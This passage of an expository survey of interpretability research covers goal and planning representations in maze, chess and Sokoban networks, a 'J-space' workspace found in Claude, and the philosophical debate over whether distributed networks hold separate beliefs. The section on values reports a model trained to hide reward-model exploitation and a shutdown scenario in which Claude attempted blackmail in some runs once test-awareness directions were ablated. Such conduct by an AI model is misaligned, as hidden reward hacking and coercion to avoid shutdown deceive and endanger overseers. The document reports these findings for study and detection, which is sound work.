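Turner supervised an early attempt to find goals inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that other researchers had rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

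The choice depended partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. If the network planned its route, the number of steps would probably matter more. The result looks more like an influence that nearby cheese triggers, as shard theory would suggest.

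The network has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The results form channels, each a rough map of where something is. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, and 11 of them tracked the cheese.

To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation instead of to the cheese.

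This control was only partial, and it worked less well for targets far from the usual path to the top-right corner. The researchers scored each attempt by the average probability the network gave to each step towards the new target. Editing one channel gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 raised it only to 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking its location.

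Mini and colleagues also measured how the cheese changed the layer's activations. Subtracting that change made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

The study found representations of a goal's location but no planner. This is a limited success for retargeting, because the channels held information about where the cheese was, not that it was worth reaching. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edits could send the network to a new place or change how strongly it favored the cheese over the corner, but they didn't make it seek a new kind of thing.

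### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of planning. The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through future moves. They used only the network that proposes moves, so any look-ahead had to be learned. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Even without the search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

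The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, two moves before the rook gets there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched every square other than the two destinations and the square they had altered. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

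One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads followed the way particular pieces move, such as a knight's jumps. Blocking the relevant heads from passing on the consequences of the third move lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

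These results show look-ahead in difficult positions, which the researchers chose as likely to require it. A search must also compare several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from one position to another.

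*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concluded that learned priors, which are general expectations about which moves are good, can override the network's look-ahead. In that case, the look-ahead influences the choice of move but is not a central decision-maker.

Jenner and colleagues looked for a planner rather than a goal, so their results leave open whether Leela stores the goal of winning anywhere. Leela does estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss, but estimating a position's value is different from storing a goal. Every game it learned from had the same goal, so there is no obvious reason training would have produced a separate, replaceable representation of it.

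### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well. The network has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. It is "model-free", meaning nobody built in a model of how the game works.

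Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network dropped some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before acting, the plans became more accurate.

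They then changed the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and added vectors from the probes to the network's activations. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that led along it. An attempt succeeded only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes:

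| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probes | Player's route: untrained probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Rerouting a box was harder than rerouting the player, and the results for untrained probes varied widely. The results are still strong evidence of a planner whose plans researchers can read and change. But the network still put the boxes on the targets in every successful attempt, so the results are not evidence that its goal can be replaced.

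### How the Sokoban network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, works out much of the planning algorithm in a network of the same design. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", many of which stand for a single direction. If a channel for "right" is active on a square, a box (or, in other channels, the player) will move right from that square. Some channels hold moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

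The network starts a path when kernels that process the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen each path one square at a time, from both ends, until the two parts meet. Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow. When two paths would push a box in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins. The network thus selects a path by competition, without a controller, much as honeybee scouts settle on a nest site.

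To test this account, the researchers erased the path channels' memory at each step, which reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' memory reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels changed the player's move 86.3% of the time, but editing the player channels worked only 53.2% of the time, because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box. Editing the channels that carry only the next move worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels pass on the result of the competition between paths, so they are no more an executive than the output step in the yes-or-no example.

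Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a planning process and a learned value function. The evidence for the planning process is very good, but it is much less clear that the network has an objective of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, stored separately from the search. The path channels hold the plan and indicate how promising each part of it is. Training penalised every step, so the network should have learned to prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but the path channels are no weaker for long routes than for short ones.

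The researchers suspected that the network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. To check, they started it with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, that each needed two more squares. The network chose the longer path. When they changed the starting point so that the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favors short routes because of how its kernels extend paths, and it has no stored preference for them that someone could find and replace.

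The goal of getting boxes onto targets is somewhat easier to find. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets and other objects are, and editing them might send a box to a different square, much as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze network. Making the network keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing the kernels that start paths at the targets. The plan-extension kernels, by contrast, mostly capture how boxes move, which would be useful for many goals. This fits Wentworth's expectation that some parts of a search depend only on the environment. Multiplying the network's recurrent weights, which include these kernels, by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

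Taufeeque and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starts and found similar path channels and kernels in them. They could not say what makes the player sometimes start pushing one box, switch to another, and then go back to the first. If the network has an executive, one might expect it to control this switching.

The chess and Sokoban networks were each trained on a single game with one aim. A language model gets a new task with almost every request, so training is more likely to produce a planner that can accept different targets. As of 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal. Even if researchers found such a planner in a language model, its target might be only the user's current request. Replacing that target would give the model a different task but could leave its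 values unchanged.

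## A shared workspace inside language models

To handle such varied requests, a language model needs a way to pass intermediate results to whichever parts of the network the task requires. If those parts all read the results from the same place, that place would be a shared channel, one of the candidates for an executive. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude has something close to this. They took the idea from a theory about the human brain.

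### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, which run in parallel and mostly separately. They compete to put information in a small shared store, the workspace, whose contents all of them can use. Someone who recognises a face in a crowd can therefore say the person's name, recall their birthday or walk towards them.

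The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast information. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe two signs of such a workspace. It holds very little at a time, and information enters it by "ignition", a sudden jump in activity once a stimulus is strong enough. The theory is meant to explain what people are conscious of, but the Anthropic researchers tested only for the functions it describes and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

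### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for directions in Claude's residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

Suppose someone slightly changes the stream at one token in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that token and, through attention, at later ones. For small changes, a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. The matrix differs from text to text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of earlier and later tokens:

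$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads a stream by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects that a concept has only in one text and leaves the model's general tendency to output the word for that concept.

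When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a mixture of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of mixtures that use only a few directions, usually 25 at most.

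Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Its J-space has readable contents from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly show the next word. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

About 25 of the J-space's directions are typically active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Researchers can locate the J-space as a set of directions, but those directions run across the same units that carry the model's other information.

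### Five properties of its contents

The researchers tested whether the contents of the J-space have five properties that people's accessible thoughts are supposed to have.

Claude can report the concepts in this workspace. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked highly just before Claude gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

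Instructions also change what appears in the J-space. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top of the list in several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Concepts that the instructions did not mention almost never appeared. Concepts that Claude was told to ignore appeared more often than those, but less often than concepts it was told to think about.

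Claude uses the J-space to reason silently. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These swaps would be less impressive if any representation of the same concept had the same effect. The researchers therefore found a direction for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part was small, typically 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming test and 10% to 15% in the reasoning test, but it had most of the effect:

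| Test of a swap | J-lens directions | Part inside J-space | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question: new answer is the likeliest | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column shows that most of what little effect the remainder had came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

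Many tasks can use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or in 101 when its strength was doubled. It tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as it was for number words.

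Routine processing does not depend on the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

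### Holding a choice and making one

Claude keeps writing Spanish after the swap, so not every consideration has to pass through the J-space. The J-space is a shared channel for some kinds of task, but even in those tasks, holding and broadcasting information is not the same as choosing. The sport experiment shows only that Claude's reports come from the J-space, and the France experiment shows that many processes can read the same content. Other experiments bear more directly on selection and control.

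In one experiment, a prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending with A. It told Claude that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. "Repeat" appeared in the J-space after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the two reversed the choice in both cases. Claude's choice therefore depended on a strategy in the J-space that was more general than the letter A or B. But the experiment does not show what turned "sad" into "switch". In the Sokoban network, editing the channels for the next move almost always changes the move, although the competition between paths takes place elsewhere. The J-space could similarly receive a decision made elsewhere in the model.

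The researchers also gave Claude artificial words that blended the names of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins, they were close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. The model was selecting between two readings of a word rather than two courses of action, and competition between the readings could produce this selection without a controller. The same switch appeared in the activations as a whole, though it became sharp slightly sooner in the J-space.

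A test of self-restraint comes closer to showing executive control. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Dehaene and Naccache, whose suggestions led to this test, compare the early J-space to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people suppress habitual responses. A simpler possible explanation is that the J-space only supplies the word to a mechanism elsewhere that suppresses it, since a system cannot avoid a word it has not identified.

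Whatever controls entry to the J-space may be a better candidate for an executive than the J-space itself. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the task affects what enters the J-space. In Hazy and colleagues' model of working memory, simple gates control what enters, so the model avoids the regress objection. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the corresponding mechanism in Claude.

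The researchers found attention heads that relay the contents of the J-space from one token to later ones. In one experiment, they added a concept to the J-space and asked Claude to report any thought that someone might have implanted. Disabling the 1% of heads most specialised for relaying J-space contents cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling them changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. Nothing suggests that these heads also weigh one consideration against another.

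The contents of the J-space can also conflict with what the model does. When the researchers began Claude's answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet Claude went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the lens to openly available models and found that AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. An executive would have to settle such conflicts, and none of the experiments shows the J-space doing so.

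### What the invited experts made of it

Anthropic published responses from three groups of experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They accept that the J-space makes information available for flexible use and that routine processing happens outside it.

Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation was that the first draft did not demonstrate ignition. They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. Anthropic's researchers responded with the blended-word experiment and the lists of unrelated words. They also found that holding a concept in the J-space moderately impaired Claude's mental arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache agree that these results point to limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the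 limits resemble those in people. *The Ignition Index* (2026) has since proposed a way to measure ignition in different kinds of language model.

Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses ordinary units. Loops in the brain can sustain activity without new input, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. It can partly make up for this by writing words and reading them back. The difference matters because an executive may have to keep a goal active through a long task.

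Anthropic ran a preliminary test of how the J-space helps Claude use information after a delay. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, sequences that started with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired Claude's predictions of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

The philosophers and cognitive scientists Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long divide the claim that Claude has a workspace into three claims. They find strong evidence for the first, that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. They see signs, but no proof, of the second, that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what effects it has. The third, that Claude has a workspace of the kind in the original theory, would also require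 separate modules that all receive the broadcast, and current contents that influence what enters next. That last condition would let the workspace coordinate the modules' work, so it comes closest to requiring an executive. Claude's silent arithmetic partly meets it, because each intermediate result shapes the next.

They also warn that part of the evidence for broadcasting may come from the method. The lens selects directions because they affect later output, so one would expect them to have unusually large effects inside the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives this concern some support. It found that, on open models, the lens was better than other linear methods at picking out features that change slowly and influence the output. Averaging over later tokens favours slow changes, so some of the J-space's apparent stability may also come from the way the researchers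 defined it. The swap experiments are less open to this objection, because a powerful direction might disrupt an answer, but that would not explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to exactly six legs.

### Replications on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, wrote the third response. Nanda was convinced that Claude has a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but offered no strong opinion on whether it resembles the brain's workspace. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

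The results were mixed. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions had a moderate effect on the contents of its J-space. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words worked well. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy to need two steps. The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thought this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

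Nanda's team also noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in Qwen's J-space after ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns. If the finding holds up, some contents of the J-space may start processes, as an executive's instructions would, rather than only supply them with information. But the results are preliminary, and ablating the tokens had little effect.

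*J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on a much older and smaller model. This is weak evidence against the findings on Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and left open whether small ones have a workspace.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) raises a more general problem, mainly about networks designed to have a workspace, one of which barely used its broadcast. Ablation can show that a network needs a channel, but not what the channel carries. Anthropic's swap experiments are therefore more informative than its ablations, because they change specific content and check whether the answer changes to match.

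### What it can reveal about values

The J-space sometimes contains signs of a goal that a model does not mention. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring systems favoured it. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-space even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal. The researchers also found neither word when they read the model with the hidden goal using the logit lens, an older method that does not correct for the later layers.

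This is useful evidence, but a word in the J-space could represent a goal or merely a topic. Nanda points out that this kind of training can make a model constantly represent the subject of its training. The lens also lists separate words without showing how they fit together. "Honest" might appear because honesty is one of the model's goals, because the user has asked about honesty, or because the model is working out how to seem honest. Many values have no single-token name, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses.

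Researchers can also use the J-space to show that good behaviour depends partly on something other than values. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers ablated these and similar directions, the share of runs in which Claude said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused because blackmail is wrong. Nanda notes that the ablation may have worked partly by keeping such words out of Claude's written reasoning, which would have affected what it wrote next.

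Another experiment tested whether ethical concepts in the J-space affect behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection based on ethical principles when interrupted during a task, then tested it without interruptions. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had to summarise work in which an AI agent had faked a software bug. Ablating the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model from before this training. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those directions.

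In a second test, the model played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive. Training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement may have come from other contents of the J-space, or from changes the lens did not detect.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass it. If a model flattered people as automatically as Claude continues a Spanish text, words for flattery, approval or pleasing the user might not appear in its J-space.

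## Whether distributed storage rules out separate beliefs and desires

A language model that habitually flatters people must store that habit somewhere in its weights, even if no words for flattery appear in its J-space. But the habit might not be stored as a separate desire to please. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that some neural networks contain no separate beliefs or desires, and that if human minds are networks of this kind, people have no beliefs or desires either.

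### What everyday explanations assume

People usually explain one another's behaviour by what they believe, want, hope or fear. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could turn out to be false, and argue that it makes three assumptions about beliefs, desires and similar states.

One assumption is that beliefs and desires have meanings that explain their effects. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow in the mountains, will usually conclude that the train will be late.

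Folk psychology also treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. When Henry wakes from a nap, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Finally, beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and one of them can do so while another has no effect. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. She may go there only because she wants to talk to her assistant, even though she might have gone just to send the e-mails if she hadn't wanted to talk to anyone. In folk psychology, which desire caused the trip is a factual question that usually has an answer.

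The same goes for beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both.

Most earlier models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A search of memory can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", and deleting that node removes only that belief.

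### Two small networks

To show how a neural network could differ, Ramsey and colleagues trained one, Network A, to judge 16 propositions about animals. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode the animal and eight encode the property:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
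| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

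Network A stores all this in 68 weights and five biases, which are constants that units add to their totals. No single number represents the proposition that dogs have fur. The network uses many of these numbers to produce each answer and reuses each number across many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in what the network did.

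They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and one more, that fish have eggs. In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B instead differed in many places, and nothing in the differences corresponded to a belief about fish eggs. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing else in common between them that one could describe in terms of units and weights. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in an important way.

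This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the extra proposition need not be what caused the widespread differences. Different random starting weights produce such differences on their own. Networks that start from different weights often still divide up their activation spaces in similar ways, so two that store the same information may have more in common than their weights suggest.

### What follows if minds are like this

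The whole argument runs as follows:

1. According to folk psychology, beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, meaningful states that cause behaviour.
2. Neural networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
3. If networks of that kind are the best account of human belief and memory, then nothing in people fits the description of a belief or desire.
4. So if minds are networks of that kind, there are no beliefs or desires.

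The networks in question have to meet three conditions. They distribute information so widely that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition. Their individual hidden units have no straightforward meaning. And their builders intend them as accounts of thinking itself, rather than of how the brain implements it. This last condition matters because a brain could use neurons to run something like a semantic network, in which case it could still have separate beliefs.

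The third step needs some defence, because a theory can be wrong about things that exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly mistaken about the planets, but the planets existed. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and later concluded that it did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. They think one has to judge how deeply the old entities differ from anything in the new theory, and that beliefs, like phlogiston, would turn out not to exist.

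The argument concludes only that if minds are such networks, people do not have beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether minds are such networks, and they offered no argument that they are. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that minds work differently. The conditional also holds if such networks are bad models of people, so it is no objection that Network A is a toy, or that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single sentence while Network A would need extensive retraining.

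Ramsey and colleagues say that the argument extends straightforwardly to desires and all similar attitudes, but they did not demonstrate this, because Network A only classifies propositions as true or false and does not select actions. The Sokoban network described earlier is a better test, and it fits the argument only in some respects. It has no separate preference for short routes that could be active on one occasion and inactive on another, but it does have identifiable channels that mark where the targets are.

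### Where a separate belief might be hiding

Critics suggested several ways in which Network A might have separate beliefs after all.

A network with distributed storage might still hold separate beliefs and desires in a code that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find it. But a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text untouched. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might contain such a hidden code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics have to show that such a code is likely and not merely possible.

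Alternatively, a belief could be a pattern of activation. When Network A classifies "dogs have fur" as true, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces a different set of values. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these patterns don't last as long as beliefs do. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, almost always without thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

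One could answer that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A dry sugar cube is still disposed to dissolve, and the network is likewise always disposed to produce its pattern for "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but argue that they cannot act separately. If Clouseau were a network like this, the same weights would underlie his reactions to "the hotel is closed" and "the train is out of service", so it would be impossible to say that he used one belief and not the other.

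This reply takes for granted that things stored in the same weights cannot have separate effects.

### Whether a separate belief needs a separate place

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects that assumption. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that a proposition's representation has no causal role because no discrete part of the network represents that proposition. This would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete part to cause anything. Egan points out that they give no argument for this requirement, and that researchers who work on distributed representations generally treat them as causes.

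Egan also mentions a very simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation although the network stores it in a distributed way. An even simpler made-up network shows how this is possible. Four input units connect to one output unit, which adds up the influences on it. The network has to output 1 for each of three items, which have these input patterns:

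$$\mathbf{k}_1=(1,1,1,1),\qquad \mathbf{k}_2=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad \mathbf{k}_3=(1,-1,1,-1)$$

To store an item, one adds a quarter of its pattern to the weights. To delete it, one subtracts the same amount.

| Items stored | Weights | Output for item 1 | Output for item 2 | Output for item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

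Deleting item 2 changes all four weights, but the network forgets only item 2. We can also calculate exactly what item 2 contributed to the network's response to item 1, which is a quarter of the dot product of their patterns, or zero. So item 2 was stored but inactive, like Alice's wish to send e-mails.

The example works perfectly because the three patterns are at right angles to one another. In Network A, the patterns for "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" share six of their eight active units, so changing the answer to one tends to change the answer to the other. Network A also has hidden units, which make it much harder to divide the weights into one contribution per proposition. Network A may therefore lack separate beliefs because of this overlap and its hidden units, rather than because of distributed storage alone.

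Transformers can store facts in a similar way. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the MLP layer as a Hebbian memory, a type of network that stores each association by adding a term to the same shared weights. The paper gives a formula that builds facts into an MLP layer without training and lets researchers edit them without retraining. The number of weights it needs for *F* facts grows in proportion to *F* log *F*, the best possible rate. Efficient, distributed storage is therefore compatible with separate facts, though a model that learned its facts through ordinary training might store them less tidily.

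Egan also argues that beliefs could be separate causes in psychology even if they correspond to nothing distinct in a description of the network's units and weights. Egan compares them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat that gene as a single thing that causes the disease, even though the chemical structure that makes it up may have no special importance in the laws of biochemistry.

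This is a good defence of the existence of beliefs, but it helps less with locating them. If a model's desire to please were distinct only in psychological terms, researchers could correctly say that the model has it and still find no part of the network they could remove to eliminate it.

### Whether people assume anything about what is inside

The philosopher Andy Clark instead argued against the first premise in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich (1994) reviews this reply in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. Clark argues that when people attribute beliefs to someone, they make no claim about how that person works inside. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he holds that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts a great deal of what it does. On this view, no discovery about the inside of a network could conflict with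 attributing beliefs and desires to it.

This reply has drawbacks. Clark accepts that beliefs and desires might not be causes in any straightforward sense, although the story of Alice requires them to be causes. The reply also seems to imply that a robot that looks up every response in a huge table has beliefs, as does a human-looking body that Martians operate by remote control. To exclude such cases, Clark adds that anything with a concept must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept before, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept.

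Stich doubts that ordinary people accept these conditions. His cat surely cannot judge that it has misapplied a concept, but his family would insist that it has beliefs. He adds that philosophers on both sides, himself included, had been guessing what "the folk" think, when only empirical research could settle it. This criticism applies equally to the first premise of the 1990 argument and to Clark's reply.

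### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

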